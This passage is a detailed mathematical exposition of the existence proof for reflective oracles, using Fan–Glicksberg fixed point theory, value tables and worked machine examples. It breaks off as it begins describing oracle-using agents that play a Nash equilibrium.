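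In 1952 Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to spaces of this kind, and so did Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*. Their theorem is the one that the proof of existence for reflective oracles uses:

*Let K be a non-empty, compact and convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff topological vector space. Let Φ assign to each point of K a non-empty convex subset of K, and let Φ have a closed graph. Then there is a point x in K with x ∈ Φ(x).*

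A topological vector space is one in which addition and multiplication by numbers are continuous. It is Hausdorff if any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and locally convex if every neighbourhood of zero contains a convex one. The space of all real-valued tables, with the product topology, has all three properties. It is Hausdorff because two different tables differ at some query, and non-overlapping intervals around their values there separate them. It is locally convex because every neighbourhood of zero contains one that restricts finitely many entries to intervals around 0 and leaves the rest free, and such a neighbourhood is convex.

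For answer tables, Glicksberg's proof reduces the theorem to the finite-dimensional one as follows. Two tables are k-close if they differ by at most 1/k on each of the first k queries. Since K is compact, there are finitely many tables in K such that every table in K is k-close to one of them. The weighted averages of these tables form a finite-dimensional set S. For each x in S, the proof replaces Φ(x) with the set of tables in S that are k-close to some member of Φ(x). This set is never empty, because every member of Φ(x) is k-close to one of the chosen tables. The new correspondence still has convex values and a closed graph.

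Kakutani's theorem then gives a table xₖ that is k-close to some member bₖ of Φ(xₖ). So xₖ is nearly a fixed point, with an error of at most 1/k on the first k queries and no guarantee about the others. A subsequence of the tables xₖ converges to a table x, and the corresponding tables bₖ also converge to x. Because the graph of Φ is closed, x ∈ Φ(x). *A short proof of Fan's fixed point theorem* (Terkelsen, 1974) proves that a fixed point exists without Kakutani's theorem, using only Brouwer's theorem and a partition of unity, which is a family of non-negative continuous functions that add up to 1 at every point.

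### Upper hemicontinuity, closed graphs and sequences

Fan's version of the theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues reproduce it, requires closed convex values and, instead of a closed graph, upper semicontinuity, which many authors now call upper hemicontinuity. This means that any open set containing Φ(x) also contains Φ(x′) for every x′ close enough to x. The sets may shrink suddenly away from x, but they can't suddenly grow or jump elsewhere. The liar's correspondence satisfies this condition because [0, 1] at the tie shrinks to {1} on the left and {0} on the right. If Φ(1/2) were just {1}, the condition would fail, because the numbers above 0.9 form an open set that contains Φ(1/2) but not the value 0 immediately to the right.

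In general, neither property implies the other. On the real line, let Φ(x) = {1/x} for x ≠ 0 and Φ(0) = {0}. The graph is closed because 1/x is unbounded near 0, so no points (x, 1/x) converge as x approaches 0. But Φ is not upper hemicontinuous at 0. Conversely, a correspondence that assigns the open interval (0, 1) to every x is upper hemicontinuous because it is constant, but its graph is not closed. The two properties are equivalent when K is compact and Hausdorff and the sets Φ(x) are closed. As Delatte remarks, the two forms of the theorem are then equivalent.

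That leaves a gap in the 2015 proof. Fallenstein and colleagues use sequences to check that the graph is closed, as Kakutani does in Euclidean space. In a general topological space, a set can contain the limits of all its convergent sequences and still not be closed. Glicksberg therefore defines a closed graph with nets, which generalize sequences by letting any directed set serve as the index set.

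The difference would matter if the oracle accepted every real number as a threshold, because there would then be uncountably many queries. The set of tables with non-zero entries for only countably many queries would contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, because a countable union of countable sets is countable. But the set wouldn't be closed. The table of all 1s is outside it, but every basic neighbourhood of that table contains a member of the set, because the neighbourhood restricts only finitely many entries and some member has 1s in those places and 0s everywhere else.

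With rational thresholds the problem disappears, because the countable product is metrizable, meaning that some notion of distance produces the same topology. Number the queries 1, 2, 3 and so on, write aₖ for the kth entry of table a, and let

d(a, b) = Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ |aₖ − bₖ|.

If two tables agree on the first k queries, the distance between them is at most 2⁻ᵏ. If the distance is below 2⁻ᵏε, their kth entries differ by less than ε. So tables converge in this distance exactly when they converge query by query. A set in a metric space is closed if and only if it contains the limits of its convergent sequences. This also applies to the graph, which is a set of pairs of tables.

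Wyeth and colleagues include this step in their existence proof, with a slightly different argument. They use the theorem, from Walter Rudin's textbook *Functional Analysis*, that a topological vector space is metrizable if countably many neighbourhoods of zero determine its topology. Their nth neighbourhood consists of the points whose first n entries are within 1/n of zero, with no restriction on the others. The check with sequences in the 2015 proof is therefore valid, though Fallenstein and colleagues don't state the reason.

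## Turning the oracle's consistency conditions into a set-valued map

To use the theorem, we need a correspondence whose fixed points are reflective oracles. The obvious candidate maps an answer table a to all the tables whose answers would be correct about the probability that each machine returns 1 when run with a. This works for the liar machine and the two players of Matching Pennies, which always halt after one call, but it fails for machines that may run forever, because their output probabilities can jump as the table changes. In the appendix to the 2015 paper, Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the jumps by adding a second table with one number for each machine. These numbers only have to agree with each other from one step of computation to the next.

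### A probability that jumps

Suppose a machine G repeats a query until the oracle answers 1, and then returns 1. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The probability that G gets a 1 within k calls is 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. For x = 0.001, this is about 0.63 after 1,000 calls and more than 0.9999 after 10,000. For any x > 0, it tends to 1 as k grows, so G returns 1 with probability 1. But if x = 0, G repeats the query forever and returns 1 with probability 0.

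Because of this jump, the obvious candidate does not have a closed graph. In a sequence of answer tables with x = 1/n, the correct answer to the query (G, 1/2) is 1 for every table. In the limit, x = 0, so G returns 1 with probability 0 and the correct answer is 0. The correct answers therefore converge to 1, which is not a correct answer for the limit table.

A cleverer proof could not rescue this candidate, because it sometimes has no fixed point at all. Let K repeat the query (K, 1/2) until it gets the answer 0, and then return 1. Let x = a(K, 1/2). If x is below 1, K is certain to get a 0 eventually and return 1, so the oracle should answer 1 with certainty, which means x = 1. If x = 1, K never halts and returns 1 with probability 0, so x should be 0. No value of x is consistent. An oracle that had to be correct about the true probability of returning 1 for every machine, including machines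 that run forever, therefore can't exist. (The examples G and K are worked here.)

### A value for every machine

Fallenstein and colleagues let each point be a pair (a, v), where a is the answer table and v is a value table. The value table assigns every machine M a number v(M) between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that M returns 1. The set of all pairs is convex and compact, like the set of answer tables alone.

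Most of these pairs don't correctly describe an oracle and its machines. For example, some have v(M) = 0 for a machine M that immediately returns 1. This isn't a problem as long as no such pair is a fixed point of the correspondence.

The entries of v constrain each other because the proof treats every configuration of a machine as a machine itself. A configuration consists of the program, its internal state, the contents of its working tapes and the positions of its heads at one moment in a computation. Fallenstein and colleagues include the initial tape contents in the definition of a machine, so the configuration M reaches after one step is a machine N that starts where M's first step ended. N has its own entry v(N), and the oracle also answers queries about N.

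The liar machine, for example, gives rise to at least three machines. One is about to call the oracle, one has received the answer 1 and is about to return 0, and one has received the answer 0 and is about to return 1. The second machine's true probability of returning 1 is 0, and the third's is 1, whatever the oracle does.

Wyeth and colleagues handle inputs the same way, since a machine together with its input string is another configuration. There are still countably many configurations, because only finitely many cells of the working tapes are non-blank at any moment. In versions where the machine reads random bits from an infinite tape, the configuration has to exclude the unread bits, or there would be uncountably many. Reading a bit is then treated as flipping a fair coin.

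### The rules for the new answers

The correspondence f assigns to each pair (a, v) the set of all pairs (a′, v′) that satisfy certain rules. The rules for a′ depend on a set R of queries and an oracle O, both chosen in advance. The oracle we want should be reflective on R and give the same answers as O everywhere else. For each machine M and threshold p:

- if (M, p) is in R and v(M) > p, then a′(M, p) = 1;
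- if (M, p) is in R and v(M) < p, then a′(M, p) = 0;
- if (M, p) is in R and v(M) = p, then a′(M, p) may be any number from 0 to 1;
- if (M, p) is not in R, then a′(M, p) is the probability that O answers 1 to (M, p).

For queries in R, these are the reflection conditions with v(M) in place of the true probability that M returns 1. Applying them only requires comparing two numbers, whether or not M halts.

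The rule for queries outside R lets us fix some answers in advance. For example, the agreeing machine, which returns the oracle's answer about itself, has three solutions, x = 0, x = 1/2 and x = 1. If we leave its query out of R and choose an O that always answers 1 to it, every fixed point of f has x = 1. That answer is also correct, so the resulting oracle is reflective on this query as well as on R (worked here). Fallenstein and colleagues use the same technique to show that for any Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it.

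Wyeth and colleagues leave this rule out. They need an oracle that is reflective on all queries, and they find the extra rule clutters the proof, though it is easy to add once one understands the rest. In their version, R contains every query, so only the first three rules remain.

### The rules for the new values

The rules for v′ depend on what M does in its first step:

| First step of M | New value v′(M) |
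|---|---|
| Deterministic step to N | v(N) |
| Coin flip that leads to N with probability r and to N′ with probability 1 − r | r·v(N) + (1 − r)·v(N′) |
| Halts with output 1 | 1 |
| Halts with output 0 | 0 |
| Halts with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |
| Oracle call on (M′, p) that leads to N₀ on the answer 0 and to N₁ on the answer 1 | (1 − q)·v(N₀) + q·v(N₁), where q = a(M′, p) |

Each rule covers only one step of the computation, an approach probability theorists call first-step analysis. They use it to find, for example, the chance that a gambler reaches a target before going broke. The chance from the gambler's current position is the average of the chances from the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities. Here the positions are configurations, and the target is returning 1.

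Under the rule for oracle calls, each call is a coin flip whose odds come from the answer table. If a machine makes the same call twice, the rule applies at each configuration, so the calls count as separate flips in the value table. For the two-call machine this gives (1 − x)², as before.

These rules apply to every machine, including those with no queries in R. A machine with queries in R may call the oracle on pairs outside R, and its value then depends on the answers copied from O. It may also pass through configurations that appear in no query in R, and its value then depends on the values of those configurations.

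The modified reflection conditions only require v(M) to lie between P(M = 1) and P(M ≠ 0), so v(M) can take any value from 0 to 1 if M halts with an output other than 0 or 1. For example, if M always returns 7, the bounds are 0 and 1. The rule could instead have assigned these machines a fixed number such as 0, and the bounds would still hold.

Wyeth and colleagues point out a small gap in the coin-flip rule. Some machines can flip a coin and halt in the same step, which leaves no configuration N after the flip, so v(N) has no clear meaning. The fix is to use the value from the halting rules instead. For example, if a machine flips a fair coin and immediately halts with output 1 on heads, its new value is 1/2·1 + 1/2·v(N′), where N′ is the configuration after tails.

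The rules determine each new entry exactly, except at ties and for outputs other than 0 and 1. The set f(a, v) is therefore a box in which each coordinate is either a single number or the whole interval [0, 1], which makes most of Kakutani's conditions easy to check. Only the rules for the answers have jumps. These jumps are between 0 and 1 and occur at ties, where the rules allow the whole interval [0, 1]. The rules for the values use only addition and multiplication, so v′ changes continuously with a and v wherever the rules determine it.

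At a fixed point, (a, v) satisfies all the rules with a′ = a and v′ = v. The answers to queries in R are then correct about the value table, and each machine's value agrees with the values of the configurations it can reach in one step. The proof later shows that if a machine halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, its value at a fixed point equals its true probability of returning 1.

### What the value table does when a machine may not halt

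The machine G, which repeats a query until it gets the answer 1, shows how the value table removes the jump. If the answer is 1, G moves to a configuration that returns 1, whose value at a fixed point is 1. If the answer is 0, G returns to the configuration it started from. Writing v for v(G), the rule for an oracle call gives

v = x·1 + (1 − x)·v, or equivalently x(1 − v) = 0.

If x is above 0, the only solution is v = 1, which is the true probability. If x = 0, the equation becomes v = v, so any value is a solution. In the unit square, with x on the horizontal axis, the solutions fill the left and top edges and form a closed set. The true probability is 1 for x above 0 but 0 at x = 0, so its graph is not closed. The one-step equation adds the other points on the left edge, much as the reflection conditions allow every answer at a tie.

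This calculation assumes that G returns to exactly the same configuration after each 0. Suppose instead that it keeps a tally of its calls, so that its configurations G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on are all different. There are then infinitely many equations:

v(Gₖ) = x + (1 − x)·v(Gₖ₊₁) for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Let uₖ = 1 − v(Gₖ) be the shortfall of each value from 1. The equations become uₖ = (1 − x)·uₖ₊₁, so if x is strictly between 0 and 1, any shortfall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − x) with each call. With x = 1/2 and v(G₀) = 0.9, the shortfalls would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, and v(G₄) would be −0.6. Table entries can't be negative, so every shortfall must be 0 and every value must be 1. The equations alone permit wrong values, which the restriction to numbers between 0 and 1 excludes. The example also shows that a single machine can require infinitely many coordinates, even if it only ever makes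 one query. This report works out both calculations itself.

For K, which waits for the answer 0 about itself, the rule gives v = (1 − x) + x·v, or (1 − x)(1 − v) = 0. If x were below 1, v would have to be 1. This is above the threshold of 1/2, so the rules for the answers would require x = 1, a contradiction. If x = 1, the equation allows any v, and the rules for the answers require only that v be at least 1/2. The fixed points therefore have x = 1 and v anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The oracle always answers 1, so K never halts. With v = 0.8, for example, the oracle still answers queries about K as though K returned 1 with probability 0.8.

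The value v(M) at a fixed point is the single number q that the stricter definition of a reflective oracle requires for each machine. Kusum uses q to define the machine's completion, a distribution that gives the output 1 probability q and the output 0 probability 1 − q. The completion divides the probability that the machine never halts between the two outputs. According to Wyeth and colleagues, machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions. For example, two different programs could both count upwards forever without returning anything. Within each program, every configuration must have the same value as the next, but no rule connects the values of the two programs. So one could have the value 0.2 throughout and the other 0.9.

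One could also handle machines that don't halt without a value table, by using answer tables alone and taking the modified reflection conditions as the rules. Then a′(M, p) = 1 if P(M = 1) > p, and a′(M, p) = 0 if P(M ≠ 0) < p. For G at x = 0, P(G = 1) is 0 and P(G ≠ 0) is 1, so the rules allow any answer at threshold 1/2 and the jump causes no problem.

The graph of this simpler correspondence is closed in general. If P(M = 1) > p for some table, then M already returns 1 with probability above p within some finite number of steps. In that many steps it can consult only finitely many entries, so the inequality also holds for all tables close enough to the first one. The same argument with the output 0 covers the other condition. (This alternative is worked here.)

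But the fixed points of the simpler correspondence satisfy only the looser definition that Leike and colleagues use. If G never halts, such an oracle could answer 0 about it at threshold 0.4 and 1 at threshold 0.7, and no single probability is consistent with both answers. A value table makes all the answers about a machine depend on one number. It also makes the rules simpler to check, since each new value depends on at most three entries of the old tables rather than on a whole computation.

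### A liar machine with a biased coin

Let B flip a coin that comes up heads with probability 1/3. On heads, B returns 1. On tails, it puts the query (B, 1/2) to the oracle and returns the opposite of the answer. Suppose B takes one deterministic step to write down the query before it calls the oracle. It then has five configurations, which we call B, C, E, Y and Z. Let x = a(B, 1/2), and let R contain every query. (This example and its variations are worked here.)

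| Configuration | First step | New value | Value at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Flips the coin and moves to Y on heads or C on tails | (1/3)·v(Y) + (2/3)·v(C) | 1/2 |
| C | Writes down the query and moves to E | v(E) | 1/4 |
| E | Calls the oracle and moves to Y on 0 or Z on 1 | (1 − x)·v(Y) + x·v(Z) | 1/4 |
| Y | Halts with output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | Halts with output 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find the fixed point, we set each new value equal to the old one and work backwards from the halting configurations. This gives v(Y) = 1 and v(Z) = 0, so v(E) = 1 − x and v(C) = 1 − x. Then

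v(B) = 1/3 + (2/3)(1 − x) = 1 − 2x/3.

The rules for the answers determine x. If v(B) were above 1/2, x would have to be 1, but then v(B) would be 1/3. If v(B) were below 1/2, x would have to be 0, but then v(B) would be 1. So v(B) must equal 1/2, which gives 2x/3 = 1/2 and x = 3/4.

In 1,200 runs of B, we expect 400 heads, and B returns 1 after each of them. In the other 800 runs, the oracle answers 1 about 600 times, making B return 0, and answers 0 about 200 times, making B return 1. B therefore returns 1 in about 600 of the 1,200 runs, which agrees with v(B) = 1/2.

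Since v(C) = 1/4, the query (C, 1/4) is another tie, but B never makes this query, so the answer doesn't affect any of the five values. The oracle may answer it with any probability. The query (B, 1/2) is the only one where B's own behaviour forces the oracle to answer with a particular probability.

As in Matching Pennies, repeated corrections can cycle without reaching the fixed point. If we start from x = 1 and the values correct for it, each change in x takes three more updates to pass back through E and C to B, and the whole cycle takes eight updates.

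The bias of the coin determines whether the oracle needs to randomise at all. If heads has probability c, then v(B) = 1 − (1 − c)x, and a tie at threshold 1/2 requires

x = 1/(2(1 − c)).

When c = 0, B is the ordinary liar machine, with x = 1/2. As c increases, x increases, reaching 1 at c = 1/2. If c is above 1/2, B returns 1 more than half the time whatever the oracle answers, so the oracle answers 1 with certainty and v(B) = c.

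Finally, suppose we leave the query (B, 1/2) out of R and copy its answer from an oracle O that always answers 1. Then x = 1, so B returns 0 whenever the coin comes up tails, and with c = 1/3 again, v(B) = 1/3. The copied answer is false, because B returns 1 with probability below 1/2. But the queries about B at all other thresholds are still in R, and their answers correctly describe how B behaves when it receives the false answer. The oracle answers 1 at threshold 0.3 and 0 at threshold 0.4.

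## Checking the conditions and reading the oracle off the fixed point

We still have to show that f has a fixed point and that the answer table at any fixed point is a reflective oracle. A fixed point exists if f meets the conditions of the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

### The space of pairs and the sets f assigns

The space of pairs (a, v) is non-empty, since it contains the pair whose entries are all 0. It is also convex and, by Tychonoff's theorem, compact.

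Each set f(a, v) must be non-empty, convex and closed. For each entry of the new pair (a′, v′), the rules either require one particular number or allow any number from 0 to 1. The rules can't conflict, because v(M) is above, below or equal to p, and the first step of M is of exactly one kind. No rule for a new entry depends on another new entry, so we can fill them in independently. Every required number lies between 0 and 1, because it is 0, 1, an entry of the old tables, a probability copied from O, or a weighted average of two old values. So f(a, v) is non-empty.

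The set is convex because any weighted average of two pairs that satisfy the rules also satisfies them. Where the rules require a particular number, both pairs have that number, so the average does too. Where the rules leave an entry free, the average still lies between 0 and 1. The same argument with limits instead of averages shows that the set is closed.

The set could be empty if we also fixed some of the values in advance. *Multibit reflective oracles*, which contains an earlier version of the proof, from January 2015, allows this only if the rules permit a new pair with the chosen values whenever the old pair has them. For example, we can fix v(M) = 0.3 for a machine that always steps back to the same configuration, because the rule is then v′(M) = v(M), but not for a machine that immediately returns 1, because the rules then require v′(M) = 1. Fallenstein and colleagues don't need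 this condition in the 2015 paper, because they fix only the answers to queries outside R, and no other rule restricts those.

### The closed graph, rule by rule

Take a sequence of pairs (aₙ, vₙ) that converges to (a, v). For each n, take a pair (a′ₙ, v′ₙ) in f(aₙ, vₙ), and suppose that these pairs converge to (a′, v′). We need to show that (a′, v′) is in f(a, v). Sequences are enough because there are only countably many entries, as *Multibit reflective oracles* notes. Each entry converges separately, so we can check the rules one entry at a time.

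We start with the values. Suppose the first step of M is an oracle call on (M′, p), which leads to N₀ on the answer 0 and to N₁ on the answer 1. Then for every n,

v′ₙ(M) = (1 − aₙ(M′, p))·vₙ(N₀) + aₙ(M′, p)·vₙ(N₁).

The three entries of the old tables on the right-hand side all converge. Sums and products of convergent sequences converge to the sums and products of their limits, so the same equation holds for the limits v′(M), a(M′, p), v(N₀) and v(N₁). The rules for coin flips and deterministic steps also hold in the limit, for the same reason. If M halts with output 0 or 1, v′ₙ(M) equals that output for every n, and so does its limit. If M halts with any other output, the rule allows every number from 0 to 1, including the limit.

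This argument could fail for a rule that used infinitely many entries. Suppose the rule defined v′(M) as the least upper bound of v(N₁), v(N₂), v(N₃) and so on. Let vₙ be 1 at Nₙ and 0 everywhere else. These tables converge entry by entry to the table of all 0s, for which the rule gives v′(M) = 0. But v′ₙ(M) is 1 for every n, so the graph would not be closed (worked here). The true probability that a machine returns 1 has the same problem because it can depend on arbitrarily late steps of the computation, which is why it jumps for G, the machine that repeats a query until the answer is 1.

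For the answers, queries outside R are immediate, because a′ₙ(M, p) is the same number for every n. For a query (M, p) in R, there are three cases:

- If v(M) > p, then vₙ(M) > p from some n onwards, because vₙ(M) converges to v(M). From then on the rules require a′ₙ(M, p) = 1, so the limit a′(M, p) is 1, as it should be.
- If v(M) < p, the same argument gives a′(M, p) = 0.
- If v(M) = p, the rules allow any a′(M, p) from 0 to 1, so there is nothing to check.

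In the last case, the proof needs the oracle's freedom at ties. Suppose the oracle always had to answer 0 at a tie. Let the threshold be 1/2 and let vₙ(M) = 1/2 + 1/n for n ≥ 2. Every vₙ(M) is above the threshold, so a′ₙ(M, 1/2) = 1 for every n, and its limit is also 1. But the limit v(M) = 1/2 is a tie, where the oracle would have to answer 0. The limit pair therefore wouldn't belong to f(a, v), and the graph wouldn't be closed.

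With the original rules, f meets all the conditions, so there is a pair (a, v) that belongs to f(a, v).

### From one step to T steps

Let (a, v) be a fixed point, and let O′ be the oracle that answers 1 to each query (M, p) with probability a(M, p). Outside R, O′ answers with the same probabilities as O. Inside R, its answers are correct about the value table. We must still show that the value table is correct about the machines.

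The rules only relate the value of a machine to the values of the configurations it can reach in one step. Fallenstein and colleagues extend this to whole computations by induction on the running time, though they don't write out the steps. Let P_T(M = 1) be the probability that M, run with O′, returns 1 within T steps, and define P_T(M = 0) in the same way. Halting counts as a step. The claim is that for every T and every machine M,

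P_T(M = 1) ≤ v(M) ≤ 1 − P_T(M = 0).

The upper bound is the probability that M has not returned 0 by step T. This includes the runs in which M is still going.

For T = 0, no machine has returned anything yet, so the claim is that v(M) lies between 0 and 1, which is true of every entry. Suppose the claim holds for some T and all machines. To prove it for T + 1, we look at the first step of M.

If M halts with output 0 or 1, then v(M) and both bounds equal that output. If it halts with any other output, the bounds are 0 and 1, so any value satisfies them. If M takes a deterministic step to N, then M returns 1 within T + 1 steps exactly when N returns 1 within T steps. Since v(M) = v(N), the claim for M follows from the claim for N.

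If M calls the oracle on (M′, p), let q = a(M′, p). Then

P_{T+1}(M = 1) = (1 − q)·P_T(N₀ = 1) + q·P_T(N₁ = 1)

≤ (1 − q)·v(N₀) + q·v(N₁)

= v(M).

The first line holds because O′ answers 1 with probability q, and later calls are independent of this answer. The second line uses the claim for N₀ and N₁ with T steps. The third line is the rule for oracle calls at a fixed point. The same argument works for a coin flip, with the coin's probability in place of q.

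The numbers 1 − v(M) satisfy the same rules as the numbers v(M), but with outputs 0 and 1 exchanged. The same argument therefore gives the upper bound, P_T(M = 0) ≤ 1 − v(M).

M can query the oracle about itself, because the argument uses only the number a(M′, p) and doesn't require running M′, the machine the query is about. The induction is on the number of steps left in M's own computation. The argument also doesn't use the rules for the oracle's answers, so the bounds hold even if those answers are false. This is why the theorem lets us choose the answers outside R freely.

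Now let T grow. Any run that returns 1 does so after a finite number of steps, so P_T(M = 1) increases towards P(M = 1), and likewise for 0. In the limit,

P(M = 1) ≤ v(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0).

If M halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, the two bounds are equal, so v(M) is the probability that M returns 1.

For example, let J flip a fair coin and return 1 on heads. On tails it flips again, and this time it returns 0 on heads and starts over on tails. Working from the rules, v(J) = 1/2 + (1/4)·v(J), so v(J) = 2/3. The bounds close in on this number as T grows (worked here):

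| Steps T | P_T(J = 1) | 1 − P_T(J = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.6875 |
| 10 | 0.6660 | 0.6680 |

The difference between the bounds is the probability that J is still running after T steps.

The 2015 paper describes the upper bound as the probability that the machine returns something other than 0 within the time limit. Taken literally, this is wrong. J can't return anything in one step, so for T = 1 that probability is 0, which is less than v(J) = 2/3. The bound has to be the probability that the machine has not returned 0 within the time limit.

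The reflection conditions now follow for every (M, p) in R. If P(M = 1) > p, then v(M) > p, so a(M, p) = 1 by the rules for the answers. If P(M = 0) > 1 − p, then v(M) < p, so a(M, p) = 0. This completes the proof of the existence theorem.

### Machines that may never halt

The proof also covers machines that may run forever, which the theorem's statement does not. Let H flip a coin that comes up heads with probability 1/5. On heads, H enters a configuration that steps back to itself forever. On tails, it behaves like J. Then H returns 1 with probability 8/15, returns 0 with probability 4/15, and never halts with probability 1/5. The bounds require v(H) to lie between 8/15 ≈ 0.533 and 11/15 ≈ 0.733.

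Let w be the value of the looping configuration. The rules allow any w from 0 to 1, and they give

v(H) = 8/15 + w/5.

So w is the fraction of the runs that never halt which the oracle counts as returning 1. With w = 1/2, for instance, v(H) = 19/30 ≈ 0.633. If R contains every query, the oracle answers 1 about H at every threshold below 19/30 and 0 at every threshold above it. The completion of H, which is the distribution that assigns the missing probability to the two outputs, then gives 1 probability 19/30 and 0 probability 11/30. An always-halting machine that returns 1 with probability 19/30 would get the same answers at every threshold except 19/30 itself, where the oracle may randomise. Queries about H therefore don't reveal that it sometimes loops. (H is worked here.)

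In general, v(M) is the cutoff where the oracle's answers change from 1 to 0, and it lies between P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0).

Completions are useful for Solomonoff-style theories of prediction, where a predictor draws a program at random and runs it. Some of these programs loop, and no oracle of this kind can identify them all. If one could, a machine could query the oracle about whether it will loop, and then loop exactly when the answer is no. According to *Multibit reflective oracles*, the previous version of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 whatever the oracle does, so defining such a predictor took several extra tricks. With completions, one can query the oracle about the machine that draws and runs a random program, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities.

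A machine can also sample from the completion of M without running M. In slides from July 2015 on Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues give a procedure that starts with the threshold 1/2. It flips a fair coin and queries the oracle about M at the current threshold. On heads, it returns the answer. On tails, it uses the answer to choose the next threshold, as in a binary search, and repeats. This machine, which we can call the sampler of M, halts with probability 1 and returns each of 0 and 1 at least as often as M does.

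Suppose the cutoff for M is 0.7. The search asks about the thresholds 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16, and the answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The sampler stops in round k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it returns 1 with probability

1/2 + 0 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …,

which is the binary expansion of 0.7. The sampler makes one call in each round and needs two rounds on average. If the search reaches the cutoff exactly and the oracle randomises there, the total still equals the cutoff. (This calculation is worked here.)

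Leike and colleagues remark that a reflective oracle is consistent in the sense that machines that run other machines get the same completion as the machines they run. The definition doesn't guarantee this. A machine that loops forever without calling the oracle and another that interprets its program can have different completions, just like the two programs that count upwards forever. If the looping machine has the cutoff 0.2, an interpreter that has to agree with it can use the sampler instead of running the program. It then halts with probability 1 and returns 1 with probability exactly 0.2. (This counterexample is worked here.)

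The cutoff for a looping machine could be a number that no program can approximate. Any machine with access to the oracle could find this number by binary search. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for every probability distribution over infinite sequences, there is a reflective oracle that makes it computable. No single oracle makes them all computable, because there are only countably many machines.

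### The step definition and the wider definition

Wyeth and colleagues call an oracle with a single cutoff for each machine a "step reflective oracle", because its probability of answering 1 drops from 1 to 0 in one step as the threshold increases. Kusum and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also use this definition.

Leike and colleagues use a wider definition that requires only the two reflection conditions, so the oracle may randomise anywhere between the two bounds. Every step reflective oracle satisfies this definition, but the converse is false.

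The wider definition predates the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues. Fallenstein and colleagues state the same two conditions in the July 2015 slides. The appendix to the 2015 paper also ends with them, although the proof just before them produces a cutoff. Wyeth and colleagues attribute the step definition to the 2015 paper, which is accurate for its proof but not for the conditions it states.

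Without a cutoff, the limit of a binary search may be random. Suppose M never halts, and the oracle tosses a fair coin for every query about M. The search then goes left or right at random at each stage, so its limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues therefore define the completed probability of output 1 as the average limit of the search, which is 1/2 here.

The average can depend on how the search chooses its thresholds. Suppose the oracle answers 0 about M at threshold 1/2 and 1 at every other threshold below 1. The usual search starts at 1/2, moves to the lower half, and then gets the answer 1 every time, so it converges to 1/2. A search that always queries the point one third of the way along its interval starts at 1/3 and continues with 5/9 and 19/27. It never queries 1/2, so it converges to 1. With a step reflective oracle, every such search converges to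 the cutoff.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the wider definition slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, but they find the definition hard to extend to machines with more than two outputs.

The two definitions are equally powerful, because any machine that can use an oracle of the wider kind can also use a step reflective oracle. We show this here by querying the oracle about the sampler of M instead of M itself. The sampler halts with probability 1, so the oracle's answers about it have a single cutoff. This cutoff lies between P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0), because the sampler returns each output at least as often as M does.

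The machines must use the new answers too, or the cutoffs would describe how they behave with the old oracle. We therefore translate every machine so that each query about a machine M′ becomes a query about the sampler of the translated M′. A single program can translate every machine, because Kleene's recursion theorem lets it insert its own text into the machines it translates. The answers that the translated machines receive then form a step reflective oracle.

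### What "not 0" means when a machine may loop

Papers on reflective oracles use ≠ in two incompatible ways. Fallenstein and colleagues write the upper bound on v(M) as P(M ≠ 0). Here "M ≠ 0" includes the case in which M never halts, so P(M ≠ 0) equals 1 − P(M = 0). Wyeth and colleagues write the upper bound as 1 − P(M ≠ 1). For this to be the same bound, "M ≠ 1" has to mean that M halts and returns 0, which excludes non-halting.

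Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The intended upper bound in both papers is 0.5. If we read P(M ≠ 0) as excluding the runs that never halt, we get 0.3 instead. If we read P(M ≠ 1) as including them, that probability is 0.7, and the upper bound, 1 − 0.7, is again 0.3. Either mistake makes the upper bound equal to the lower one, so the oracle would have to be correct about the probability of returning 1 even for machines that might never halt.

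No oracle can do that, as shown by the example of K, the machine that waits for the answer 0 about itself. Writing the condition as P(M = 1) ≤ v(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0) avoids the ambiguity.

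## Agents that consult the oracle play a Nash equilibrium

Now that we know a reflective oracle exists, the two programs that play Matching Pennies can use one to choose their actions. Fallenstein and colleagues construct an agent that picks its action with a single call to the oracle, and prove that several such agents in one environment play a Nash equilibrium. *Probabilistic oracle machines and Nash equilibria*, an online post that announced a draft of the paper, credits Christiano with suggesting this kind of oracle in a comment.

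### An agent that makes one call

The agent's environment is a probabilistic oracle machine W, called the world program. W simulates everything that happens, including the agent's own deliberation, and returns a description of the outcome. If the agent is unsure about its environment, W first picks a hypothesis at random, with the probabilities the agent assigns, and then simulates it. The agent is a machine A inside W, and for now it has two actions, 0 and 1.

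To compare actions, the agent needs a model of what would happen if it took each one. Fallenstein and colleagues write this model as a machine W_A(b), which returns the outcome when the agent's output is replaced by b. They require W_A(b) to give the same result as W when b is the action the agent actually takes. In their example, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, so W_A(0) returns $20 and W_A(1) returns $15.

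A utility function u assigns each outcome a rational number between 0 and 1, and U(b) is the expected utility of W_A(b). The agent should choose the action with the higher expected utility. If the two are equal, it may choose either action or randomise. This is the rule of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its causal influence on the outcome rather than by what it is evidence for (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

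The agent can't estimate U(b) by running W_A(b) many times, because the environment may contain other agents that do the same, and the simulations would never end. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E. It runs W_A(1) and W_A(0) once each and obtains the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two simulated outcomes. It then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

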